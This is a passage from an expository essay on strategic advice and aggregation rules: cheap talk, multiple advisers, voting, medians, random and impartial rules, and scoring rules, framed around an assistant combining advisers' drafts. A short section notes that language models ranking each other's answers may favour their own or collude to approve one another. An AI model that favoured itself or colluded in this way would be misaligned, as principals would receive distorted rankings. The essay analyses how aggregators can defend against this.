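Call the switch points $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, with $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_N = 1$ at the ends. A manager who knows only that the state is in a certain interval does best to choose its midpoint. At the switch point $\theta_n$, the salesperson's ideal must be halfway between the midpoints on either side:

$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2} + \frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right).$$

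Rearranging gives

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n = (\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}) + 4b,$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The salesperson is always tempted to claim that the state is in the next interval up. To remove that temptation, the next interval has to be so long that its midpoint would be too high even for the salesperson.

If the first interval has length $\ell$, then $N$ intervals have a total length of $N\ell + 2bN(N-1)$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if

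$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

When $b = 0.12$, two intervals are possible because $2 \times 2 \times 0.12 = 0.48$ is less than 1, but three are not because $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.12 = 1.44$ is more than 1. The first interval has length $(1-0.48)/2 = 0.26$, so the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the manager's discounts are their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. If the right discount is exactly 0.26, the salesperson would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of the manager's discounts, so the salesperson is indifferent between them.

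| Bias | Most intervals | Switch points | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With a single interval the manager has learned nothing, chooses 0.5 and bears the full loss of 1/12.

The salesperson's bias reduces the information they convey without raising the average discount, which is 0.5 however many intervals there are. The lost information hurts the salesperson too. With $b = 0.12$, their average loss is about 0.050, but it would be 0.014 if they could guarantee an honest figure.

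The table shows the best case. There is always another equilibrium, known as babbling, in which the salesperson's words have no connection with the truth and the manager rightly ignores them. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect informative advice instead. If higher states always go with higher messages, and higher messages with higher actions, then under a standard technical condition only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of inferior strategies, and it is informative. Players who keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy also reach this equilibrium.

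### The cost of drawing correct inferences

Two assumptions support these results. The manager knows the size of the bias, and the manager draws the correct inference from every message. (Later sections describe how people, learning algorithms and language models actually behave.)

Drawing correct inferences can leave the manager worse off. If the manager granted every request, a salesperson with a bias of 0.12 would ask for 0.12 too much each time, and the manager's average loss would be at most 0.0144, less than half the 0.035 in the table. But a manager who reconsiders after hearing a request for 0.62 would infer that 0.50 was right and grant only 0.50, and a salesperson who expected that would ask for more. Wolitzky notes that, in general, more outcomes are achievable when the principal can commit to a response in advance. An aggregator can make that commitment by following a published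 rule.

Overestimating the bias also increases the manager's loss. If the true bias is 0.12 but the manager believes it is 0.2, the manager interprets the two messages as "below 0.1" and "above 0.1" and responds with discounts of 0.05 and 0.55. The salesperson then switches messages at 0.18, and the manager's average loss rises from 0.035 to 0.048.

### Asking a second adviser

The obvious remedy for biased advice is to consult a second adviser. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study a principal with two advisers who both know the state exactly. Since the second adviser has no new evidence, any benefit has to come from setting one adviser against the other.

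Suppose both advisers want a higher discount than the manager does. If they report simultaneously, the manager could adopt the lower of their two figures. An adviser who exaggerates while the other is honest changes nothing, and one who understates gets a worse result. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the manager learns the exact state.

Krishna and Morgan prove that when two advisers speak in turn and hear each other, no equilibrium reveals every state, whatever the directions of their biases. If the first adviser exaggerates slightly, the second would rather repeat the exaggeration than correct it. Full revelation is possible when the advisers report simultaneously, but Krishna and Morgan add that it fails if the advisers observe the state with even a tiny amount of noise.

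A second adviser who leans the same way is of no use. In one example, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Consulted alone, the less biased adviser can distinguish four intervals, and the principal's average loss is 0.0083. If neither adviser knew about the other, the principal could combine their answers and reduce the loss slightly, to 0.0081. But if they do know and the principal relies on both, the best achievable loss is 0.0247, so the principal does better to consult only the less biased adviser. The loss is higher because the more biased adviser moves the top switch point down from 0.60 to 0.34, which forces the lower ones down too.

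Opposite biases do help. For example, the salesperson with a bias of 0.12 could be joined by an accountant who wants a lower discount than the manager does. The accountant names a figure first. If the salesperson then names one at least 0.24 higher (twice the salesperson's bias), the manager adopts the salesperson's figure. Otherwise, the manager adopts the accountant's.

Suppose the right discount is 0.50. If the accountant reports 0.50, the salesperson, whose ideal is 0.62, can overrule it only with 0.74 or more. That is no closer to 0.62 than 0.50 is, so the salesperson agrees. If the accountant instead reports 0.45, the salesperson can overrule it with 0.69, and does so because 0.69 is much closer to 0.62 than 0.45 is. The accountant ends up with a higher discount than an honest report would have produced, and so has no reason to understate.

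The manager therefore learns the exact state whenever it is below 0.76. Above that, the salesperson would have to overrule with a figure greater than 1, which the manager would never accept. The manager then learns only that the state is above 0.76 and chooses 0.88. The average loss falls from 0.035 to about 0.001. The accountant's bias can be any size because the calculation doesn't depend on it.

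However, at least one of the advisers has to be moderate. Krishna and Morgan call an adviser an extremist if it prefers the most extreme action to the right one in every state, which here means a bias of 1/2 or more in either direction. Two extremists on opposite sides reveal nothing, at least in equilibria where higher states lead to higher actions. The order in which the advisers speak can also matter. If an extremist with a bias of −1/2 speaks first and a moderate with a bias of 1/3 speaks second, the principal learns every state below 1/3, even though the moderate would reveal nothing alone. If the extremist speaks second, with the same sizes of bias, the principal learns nothing.

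*A model of expertise* (2001), the published version of the paper, adds that if the advisers have opposite biases and the debate lasts long enough for a rebuttal, there is an equilibrium in which the principal learns every state.

### Several issues at once

When a decision is about one number, advisers can only push it up or down. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that if the decision involves several issues, two advisers can almost always reveal everything, however far their interests are from the principal's.

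*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a policymaker who has to divide a budget between education, the military and healthcare. Two analysts know the best division, but the left-wing analyst wants to spend more than that on education, and the right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military.

Each budget is a point, with military spending on the horizontal axis and education spending on the vertical axis. Healthcare gets whatever is left. If the best budget is the point $\theta$, the left-wing analyst's ideal lies directly above it and the right-wing analyst's ideal lies directly to its right. The policymaker lets the left-wing analyst alone determine military spending and the right-wing analyst alone determine education spending.

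The left-wing analyst can then move the result only along a horizontal line. If the other analyst is honest, that line passes through $\theta$. Let $k$ be the distance from $\theta$ up to the analyst's ideal. If the analyst misreports military spending by $s$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared distance from the result to that ideal as

$$s^2 + k^2.$$

This is smallest when $s = 0$, however large $k$ is. The analyst would like to raise education spending but can't, and agrees with the policymaker on military spending. The same reasoning applies to the right-wing analyst, so the policymaker learns both numbers.

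Neither adviser's bias has to be confined to a single issue. Each adviser needs influence only along a line perpendicular to its own bias, because the point on that line closest to the adviser's ideal is also the principal's best point. If the biases are not parallel, the two lines cross, and movements along them can together reach every point on the plane. The construction fails if the biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite ones, because the lines then coincide.

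### Limited budgets and unknown biases

Ambrus and Takahashi point out that real budgets have limits. Suppose the best division is 0.3 for the military, 0.5 for education and 0.2 for healthcare. The left-wing analyst honestly reports 0.3 for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 0.8 for education. These add up to 1.1, which exceeds the budget. The policymaker knows that someone has lied but not who, and needs a response that neither analyst would want to provoke.

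In this example, the policymaker can give everything to healthcare, which neither analyst ever prefers to the best budget. But suppose the left-wing analyst also wanted to cut the military. If that analyst's bias is large, its worst budget spends everything on the military, which is what a strongly biased right-wing analyst would like. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the possibilities are limited and the biases are large, full revelation requires an outcome that both advisers like least, and these two analysts have no such outcome. Full revelation is always possible when the biases are small enough that their sizes add up to no more than half the greatest distance between any two states.

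It would be odd to give healthcare the whole budget because two reports differ by a fraction of a percent, and hard to justify if the difference might be an honest mistake. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, propose a less drastic rule. In the original example, each analyst reports a complete budget, and the policymaker adopts the lower figure for education and the lower figure for the military, then gives the rest to healthcare. Small discrepancies then have small consequences, and an analyst who lies still can't get more of what it wants. They prove that a rule of this kind works whenever full revelation is possible, in a setting where biases may be arbitrarily large. However, they assume that advisers don't anticipate mistakes and plan around them.

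They are mainly concerned with a principal who doesn't know which way the advisers lean. Battaglini's construction depends on knowing this, because it gives each adviser influence at right angles to its bias. If the left-wing analyst secretly wants 0.1 more for the military as well, it will overstate military spending by exactly 0.1, and the policymaker will see nothing wrong.

Meyer and colleagues show that full revelation remains possible if and only if it would be possible for every pair of directions the biases might have. In the budget example, the rule of adopting the lower figures still works if both analysts want more spending on education and the military, in proportions the policymaker doesn't know. But if the left-wing analyst might want to cut military spending, full revelation is impossible. A principal can therefore obtain full revelation without knowing how biased the advisers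 are, but needs to rule out certain directions of bias.

### When a ranking is credible

An adviser who ranks options can't exaggerate the merits of all of them, as one who gives numbers can, because raising one option in a ranking lowers another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that this constraint can make a ranking believable even when no statement about a single option would be.

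In one model, a professor recommends students to an employer. Each student's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer hires anyone whose expected quality is above 0.6. The professor wants every student to get a job, so the employer learns nothing from praise for a single student. But if the professor ranks two students, the employer expects a quality of 2/3 from the higher-ranked one and 1/3 from the other, and hires only the first. The professor gains more from placing a better student, so ranking them honestly is the professor's best choice.

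The general condition is that the adviser and the principal both want a higher action for an option of higher quality. They can disagree completely about how high. With the squared losses used earlier, take two options with qualities $\theta_H > \theta_L$ and let the principal respond with action $a_H$ to the one ranked higher and $a_L$ to the other. An adviser with the same bias $b$ on both options gains

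$$2(\theta_H-\theta_L)(a_H-a_L)$$

by ranking them honestly instead of in reverse. The bias has cancelled out. An adviser who exaggerates far too much to be believed about either option can still be trusted about which one is better.

As the number of independent options grows, a complete ranking reveals nearly everything, because an option's place among hundreds of others is a good guide to its quality. But it doesn't reveal anything that all the options have in common. An investor can learn from a ranking of many stocks which are likely to do better than the others, but not whether the whole market will fall. Similarly, a manager can't learn from a ranking of drafts whether the best one is good enough to send.

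Advisers may also prefer not to give a complete ranking. If a professor ranks three students, an employer expects qualities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and hires one. If the professor names the top two without saying which is better, the employer expects a quality of 5/8 from each and hires both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this might explain grade inflation at highly ranked universities.

Favouritism weakens a ranking without necessarily making it worthless. Suppose an adviser's bias is 0.1 greater for option 1 than for option 2. From Chakraborty and Harbaugh's formula for this case, the adviser will put option 2 first only if it is better by about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the whole scale. A principal who knows this makes allowances:

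| Adviser's ranking | Expected quality of option 1 | Expected quality of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite (option 1) first | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Option 2 first | 0.25 | 0.75 |

An adviser who ranks against its own favourite gives much stronger evidence than one who ranks in its favour. Adjusting for this is enough for differences in bias of up to 1/2. For larger differences, the principal also has to change how much weight each option's quality gets.

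The result has two further limits that matter for panels. First, the adviser can have a reason to lie when the principal has private information. If the employer also interviews the candidates, the professor might rank a weak student above a strong one who is likely to do well in the interview anyway. Other advisers' reports can create much the same incentive. Second, the adviser and the principal must agree on the right order. If adviser 1 wants A above B because adviser 1 wrote A, they disagree about the order itself, and the argument does not show that adviser 1's ranking of A and B is credible.

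### Advisers who share the principal's goal

Even advisers with no bias sometimes misreport because, as Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out, a vote matters only when it tips the result. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this idea to juries in 1998.

Suppose three advisers all want the manager to send a draft if it is sound and hold it back if it is flawed. The draft is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each adviser reads it independently and judges it correctly 70% of the time. The assistant will send the draft only if all three approve.

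Consider an adviser who thinks the draft is flawed. Its vote makes a difference only if the other two approve. If they are honest, then two advisers have judged the draft sound and one has judged it flawed. The probability that the draft is sound is then

$$\frac{0.7^2 \times 0.3}{0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.3^2 \times 0.7} = 0.7.$$

The adviser should therefore approve the draft despite believing, on its own evidence, that it is flawed. Honest voting isn't an equilibrium.

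Nor can all three approve every time, because their votes would then carry no information. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's approach gives for this example, an adviser who thinks the draft is flawed approves it anyway about 31% of the time. The effect on the manager is mixed:

| Rule and behaviour | Sound drafts sent | Flawed drafts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 34% | 3% |
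| Unanimity, strategic votes | 50% | 14% |
| Majority, honest votes | 78% | 22% |

Under unanimity, the misreporting slightly reduces the overall error rate, from 34% to 32%, but a majority vote is wrong only 22% of the time. The difference grows with the size of the panel. With eleven advisers who vote strategically, unanimity lets through about 21% of flawed drafts, compared with 8% under majority rule. Requiring everyone to agree encourages each adviser to disregard its own doubts, even though the rule seems cautious.

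Majority rule also removes the reason to misreport in this example. An adviser's vote then decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. Their judgements cancel out, so the adviser's own evidence is the best guide. Austen-Smith and Banks found more generally that when advisers share a goal, voting according to one's own evidence is rational only if the voting rule is already the best way of combining that evidence. An aggregator that finds such advisers misreporting should therefore consider changing the rule before blaming them.

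## Rules that remove the gain from misreporting

To use a rule under which no adviser ever gains by lying, an aggregator has to limit the options, assume something about what the advisers want, leave part of the result to chance, or favor some advisers or options over others. When the request is as vague as "a good one", the assistant may be unable to tell whether a particular rule's conditions hold.

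### A vote between two options

If the manager has already ruled out C and D, the assistant can hold a majority vote between A and B. B wins by two to one, and adviser 1 can't change that. With an odd number of advisers, majority voting is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all advisers alike and both options alike. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) traces this result to a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May. If the rule needn't treat both options alike, the assistant can set a quota instead, such as sending A unless all three advisers prefer B.

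Coalitions can't manipulate these votes either. Advisers who want A to win have already voted for it, so they can't give it any more votes.

The assistant can count the options without knowing the manager's goal, but it needs some view of what makes a draft good to cut four drafts to two. It also can't safely leave that cut to the advisers, because Adviser 1 would gain by keeping B out of the final vote, where he can't stop it from beating A.

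### The median

A rule can remove the gain from misreporting with more than two options if the options lie on a line and each adviser has single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Suppose five advisers are choosing the length of the letter, and their ideal lengths are 100, 150, 200, 300 and 450 words.

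| Adviser 4's report (ideal: 300) | Mean of the five reports | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (honest) | 240 | 200 |
| 600 | 300 | 200 |
| 120 | 204 | 150 |

Under the mean, adviser 4 gets exactly its ideal length by doubling its report. Under the median, any report above 200 leaves the result unchanged, and a report below 200 moves the result further from 300. No adviser can gain by misreporting under the median, because an adviser can move it only by reporting a figure on the opposite side of the median from its ideal, which moves the result further from that ideal.

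If the assistant used the mean and accepted reports from 0 to 500, the advisers could end up with three reporting 0 and two reporting 500, and none could do better by changing its report. The mean would be a reasonable 200 words, but the assistant could no longer learn anyone's ideal length from the reports.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) considers rules that ask each adviser only for its ideal point. Some of these rules are strategy-proof, treat advisers alike, and never choose a point that everyone likes less than some other. Every such rule takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n-1$ fixed values that the designer chooses in advance. With five advisers, putting two fixed values at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the reports. Setting all four fixed values to 250 would keep the letter at 250 words unless all five advisers wanted it shorter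 or all five wanted it longer.

The median does not depend on how far the other reports are from it, which is useful against exaggeration but wastes information when advisers are honest. If their errors follow a normal distribution, a large panel needs about 57% more members for its median to be as accurate as the mean of the original panel.

The members of a group can't all gain by misreporting together. The median would rise above 200 only if some adviser whose ideal is 200 or less reported more than 200, and that adviser would be worse off. But this protection depends on each adviser looking after its own interests. A company that controlled advisers 3, 4 and 5 could have all three report 450 and get a letter of 450 words.

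Single-peakedness is hard to verify. The assistant can't tell from an adviser's ideal point how the adviser compares other points, so it would need complete rankings. The honest rankings of the four drafts (ABCD, BACD and BADC) are single-peaked along a line in the order C, A, B, D, which might run from the most formal draft to the most casual. If Adviser 1 falsely reports ACDB, no line fits all three rankings, because a single-peaked adviser's last choice must be at one of the line's two ends and three different drafts now come last.

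An assistant that fixed the order of the drafts in advance could refuse rankings that didn't fit it, which would block this lie. But it would also refuse an honest ranking from adviser 1 that put B last because of the wrong price. "A good one" covers price, tone, length and much else, so there is little reason to expect honest rankings of drafts to fit a single order.

A set of complete rankings doesn't always have a median. Under the Kemeny assumption, each adviser has a single peak, its own ranking, but the rankings don't form a line. For example, a median of ABC, BCA and CAB would have to lie between every two of them. It would then rank B above C, C above A and A above B, which is impossible.

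### Choosing by chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives three examples of strategy-proof rules that work for any number of options. The first draws one adviser's ballot at random and selects its top option, a method known as random dictatorship. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, and the third tosses a coin to decide which of the other two to use. Applied to the honest rankings of the drafts, they give these chances of winning:

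| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Random pair, then majority vote | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Coin toss between the two | 33% | 58% | 8% | 0% |

Under random dictatorship, an adviser's ballot either has no effect or decides the outcome, so the adviser should put its true favourite first. The assistant can also copy the whole ballot it draws, which gives the manager a complete ranking and still gives advisers no reason to lie.

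Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof random rule is a mixture of two kinds of scheme. In one kind, only a single adviser can affect the result. In the other, the result always comes from a fixed pair of options. Random pairs can produce bad winners. In the table, C has a 17% chance of winning even though all three advisers rank it below both A and B. If there are at least three options and a rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorships remain, though they may give some advisers a better chance of being chosen than others. Gibbard thought all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

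Their main defect is that they waste information. In the earlier example, where each adviser judged a draft correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote became more accurate as the panel grew, but a random dictator would be right 70% of the time regardless of the panel's size. The results are also erratic, since the same three ballots could lead to A being sent today and B tomorrow. One saboteur among three advisers would determine the result a third of the time.

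Random dictatorship is also bad at finding compromises. Suppose nine advisers rank four drafts. Three put A first, three put C first and three put D first, but all rank B second. B would beat each rival by six votes to three, but random dictatorship never selects it. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) cites a proof that, with $m$ options, no strategy-proof random rule can guarantee more than a $2/m$ chance of selecting an option that beats every other by majority vote. With four drafts the limit is 50%, which the random-pair rule achieves.

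Brandt and Lederer study a weaker standard, which Postlewaite and Schmeidler first considered in 1986. It counts a lie as profitable only if the lie would benefit an adviser with a given ranking however strongly the adviser felt about each option. One rule that meets this standard selects the majority favourite if there is one, and otherwise picks at random from all the options. With the manager's drafts, it would select B every time. The rule isn't fully strategy-proof, because an adviser who thinks the majority favourite mediocre might misreport to create a cycle, hoping that the random pick gives a better option. This can't happen if a majority favourite exists whatever the adviser reports. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch found in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) that sets of rankings with a majority favourite are essentially the largest domain on which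 attractive strategy-proof random rules exist.

When the principal's goal is unstated, random dictatorship has the advantage of requiring no assumption about what the advisers want, except that each prefers their own first choice. The assistant has to check that advisers cannot predict or influence the draw and that nobody can repeat it until they like the result.

Coalitions can manipulate random dictatorship. Suppose one adviser values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and another values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. Honest ballots give each an expected value of 0.5. If both put B first, B is certain to win and each gets 0.9. The misreporting produces a compromise that honest ballots would never select, so it may well help the principal too. But either adviser could get an expected 0.95 by returning to an honest ballot while the other still put B first.

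### Advisers who are among the options

When models rank one another's answers, each adviser has an interest in where its own answer is ranked. Under an impartial rule, an adviser's report cannot affect the position of its own answer. This removes the reason to rank rivals dishonestly low, and it also prevents sincere self-favouritism, of the kind Ansari and colleagues measured, from raising a model's own answer.

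Common methods aren't impartial, because agents can improve their own positions by changing whom they endorse. *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2007) showed this for simple approval counts and for PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies agents who approve of one another and care only about being selected. A rule is impartial if agents can't affect their own selection by changing their reports. No impartial rule that selects one agent without using chance can guarantee that the winner has any approvals, even when some agent does. Suppose agents 1 and 2 approve of each other, there are no other approvals, and the rule selects agent 1. If agent 2 withdraws its approval, agent 2 becomes the only agent with an approval. But the rule can't select agent 2, because agent 2 would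 then have gained by changing its report.

One solution is to divide the agents at random into two groups. To select one winner, the aggregator picks a group by coin toss and chooses the agent in it with the most approvals from the other group. This rule is impartial, meaning that an agent's approvals cannot affect its own chance of winning. The most popular agent has a one in two chance of being in the chosen group, and on average half of its approvals come from the other group, so the winner's expected number of approvals is at least a quarter of the most popular agent's. No impartial rule can guarantee more than half of that maximum when selecting one agent, but the best possible guarantee approaches the maximum as the number of winners grows.

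An assistant that needs a complete ranking can use the Committee algorithm from *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, by Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues. For example, it could use the algorithm when twelve models each answer a question and rank all twelve answers.

1. Choose three of the models at random to form a committee.
2. Reserve places 1, 4, 7 and 10 for the first member, places 2, 5, 8 and 11 for the second, and places 3, 6, 9 and 12 for the third.
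3. For each member, combine the other two members' rankings using Borda, Kemeny or a similar rule, and put the member's answer in its nearest reserved place. If the other two rank the first member's answer sixth, it goes in place 7.
4. Combine all three members' rankings, and fill the nine remaining places with the other models' answers in that order.

A member's ranking does not affect where its own answer goes, and the rankings of the nine models outside the committee have no effect at all. The reserved places prevent two members from needing the same position.

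The guarantee depends on a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For $n$ models, the committee needs

$$k = 1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{n^3}{\varepsilon}$$

members. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every answer then finishes within $k$ places of a position that the original rule could have given it if the share of models preferring one answer to another had changed, for each pair, by less than $\varepsilon$. This is a weak promise for small panels. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 1,000 models, the formula asks for a committee of more than 4,600. With 100,000 models it asks for about 7,400, and only there does the guarantee begin to mean something.

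Simulations with panels of realistic size gave more encouraging results. Kahng and colleagues generated honest rankings by 8 to 40 players, which varied around a common true order, and counted how many of the players' pairwise judgements each combined ranking agreed with. The Committee algorithm came close to the Kemeny rule, which maximises this count. At one moderate level of disagreement, a random ranking would have reached only about 65% of the maximum.

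However, no impartial rule can always stay close to Borda. The other players' rankings can leave everyone so nearly tied that one player's own ballot determines whether Borda puts that player first or last. An impartial rule has to ignore that ballot when placing that player, so in at least one of the two cases it will probably put the player at least a third of the list away from Borda's position.

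The assistant can tell that the advisers are among the options without knowing the manager's goal, but it can't tell whether they care only about their own positions. A model that favours others from its own family can still push their rivals down the ranking. A job applicant in third place might gain by getting weaker applicants placed first and second, since the employer may then look further down the list. Kahng and colleagues considered preventing this with a stricter condition, that no one can affect who ranks above them, but concluded that it probably rules out every reasonable method.

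Impartial rules are also very vulnerable to collusion. Two models can agree to approve each other's answers without lowering their own chances of winning. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that prevents even pairs from gaining through collusion can do little better than choosing at random. With ten models and one winner, such a rule can't guarantee more than a ninth of the maximum number of approvals, while a random choice guarantees a tenth. If the assistant knows which models belong to the same company, it can put them all in one group, where their approvals can't help one another, but this doesn't protect against alliances it doesn't know about.

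### Favouring one adviser or a default

The last way to remove the gain from misreporting is to treat advisers unequally. A dictatorship is strategy-proof, but Athanasoglou and colleagues found other strategy-proof rules that give the remaining advisers some say. In their "semi-dictator" rules for two advisers, one adviser supplies the ranking and the other decides the order of the options in certain neighbouring positions. For example, adviser 2 could rank the four drafts, and adviser 3 could decide the order of whichever two adviser 2 put last. Adviser 2's ranking is BACD and adviser 3 prefers D to C, so the result is BADC.

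With more options, the second adviser can decide several pairs of places, but there must be at least one place between each pair and the next. Without that gap, the lead adviser can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose the lead adviser's true ranking is ABCDE, the second adviser's is BADCE, and the second adviser decides the order within places 1 and 2 and within places 3 and 4. Honest reports produce BADCE, at distance 2 from the lead adviser's true ranking. If the lead adviser instead reports ACBDE, the result is ACBDE, at distance 1, because the second adviser also ranks A before C and B before D.

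For two advisers, these are the only strategy-proof rules that treat all options alike and respect every pairwise judgement both advisers share. They give the second adviser little power. With ten drafts, it can decide at most three of the 45 pairs.

The two advisers can't both gain by misreporting together. Honest reports would give a result between their rankings, so any result closer to one ranking is further from the other. Deciding which adviser to put in charge is harder, because the manager would want the one whose aims are closest to the manager's own, and the assistant can't identify that adviser if the manager has never stated those aims.

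A rule can instead treat the advisers alike and favour some of the options. In many cases, a rule that treats the advisers alike has to favour some options. Athanasoglou and colleagues show that a rule for rankings can treat all advisers alike and all options alike only if every prime factor of the number of advisers is greater than the number of options. Three advisers and four drafts do not meet this condition. Lederer's computer search found strategy-proof rules for a panel of that size that treat the advisers alike, so those rules must favour some of the drafts.

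One way to favour options openly is to start with a default ranking and change it only in ways that improve it for the advisers. Bossert and Sprumont (2014) showed in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation* that rules of this kind meet the weaker condition of betweenness strategy-proofness. Athanasoglou (2016) found that with three options these rules are also strategy-proof under the Kemeny assumption, though another ranking may sometimes suit the advisers better than the one the rule produces. This protection doesn't extend to four or more options, so it wouldn't cover the manager's drafts.

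Defaults don't necessarily stop coalitions either. Under the Kemeny rule, the three advisers' honest reports produced ABC only because the rule broke a tie in favour of alphabetical order, but two advisers still reversed the third's ranking by both reporting CBA.

If the assistant bases the default on which letters the manager has sent before, it uses some evidence of what the manager wants that no adviser can alter in today's report. But an adviser who expects today's choice to affect later defaults has a reason to influence it, and a rule that is strategy-proof for a single decision doesn't remove that reason.

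## Paying for honest reports

An aggregator can leave the rule unrestricted and instead reward advisers so that they lose more by lying than they gain. The reward can be money, points or a larger say in future decisions. The rewards an aggregator can offer depend on what it will later observe. If the manager sends draft B, the client's reply shows whether a forecast about B was right. But nobody sees how the client would have replied to the other drafts, and a question such as which draft is best written may never get an answer.

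### When the outcome is visible

Suppose the manager has settled on a draft, and the assistant asks an adviser for the probability $p$ that the client will accept it. Let $r$ be 1 if the client accepts and 0 otherwise, and let the adviser's payment be $1-(p-r)^2$. An adviser who believes that the true probability is $b$ expects to fall short of the full payment by

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

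The report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p = b$, so the adviser does best by reporting honestly. An adviser who believes 70% expects 0.79 from reporting 70%, 0.75 from reporting 90% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

This formula is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. A scoring rule is proper if honesty maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Paying every forecaster a flat $5 is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives nobody a reason to be accurate (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*).

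Many natural formulas are not proper. If the payment is $1-|p-r|$, an adviser who believes the probability is 70% expects 0.58 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from claiming certainty. Even the quadratic score works only for advisers who aim to maximize their average payment. Reporting 50% guarantees a payment of 0.75 whatever the client does, which might tempt an adviser who dislikes risk.

### When the report decides what happens

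The quadratic score can fail to reward honesty if the manager uses the forecasts to choose which draft to send. Suppose one adviser believes the client would accept draft A with probability 60% and draft B with probability 5%. The manager sends whichever draft has the higher forecast, and the assistant scores the forecast for that draft. If the adviser is honest, the manager sends A and the adviser expects a score of 0.76. If the adviser says A has no chance, the manager sends B and the adviser expects 0.95, because B's rejection is easier to predict than A's outcome.

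Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues show that it also arises in a market where experts take turns revising a public forecast and each is paid for the improvement in its quadratic score. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is forecast to be more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for the correction.

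One repair is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score by the chance of the option chosen. If $q_a$ is the chance of choosing option $a$ and $S_a$ is the expected score for the forecast about it, the adviser expects

$$\sum_a q_a \cdot \frac{S_a}{q_a} = \sum_a S_a.$$

Giving more weight to less likely choices cancels out the differences in their chances, so the adviser can't gain by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to the questions less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

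They also prove that a decision market needs the randomness, because experts have no reason to be accurate about an option that the company will never try. The manager would therefore sometimes have to send a draft that everyone expects to fail. The chance of that can be tiny, but if it is 1%, the score must be multiplied by 100 when it happens. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) says this makes payments highly variable and exposes the principal to large worst-case losses.

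That paper's alternative is to score forecasts of something that can be observed for every option, whichever one the principal chooses. For instance, a test reader could rate all four drafts, and the assistant could pay advisers for predicting the ratings. The manager could then always send the draft with the best forecast. But this doesn't solve the problem of the unstated goal, because someone still has to decide that the test reader's ratings are a good guide to what the manager wants.

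Advisers' uncertainty about each other's reports can also take the place of a random choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers advisers who report simultaneously. None of them knows what the others will report, so each must allow for any option winning, and honesty can be strictly best even though the principal always follows the reports.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between predictors, scored on accuracy. If two predictors have the same information, steering the manager towards an easily predicted draft helps both equally, so neither gains on the other. But relative payment isn't enough by itself when one adviser knows more. The energy expert was also paid relative to an earlier forecast, and profited from lying because that forecast was wrong about solar.

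The simplest fix is to ask one adviser for a recommendation and pay it a share of the profit. The adviser then wants the option with the highest expected profit, and the company can follow the advice every time. Chen and colleagues show that such payments exist for any principal who maximises an expected value, and for some others. But their method works for only one adviser, and the principal must be able to measure success. A manager who has asked for "a good one" can't yet do that.

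### Advisers with a stake in the decision

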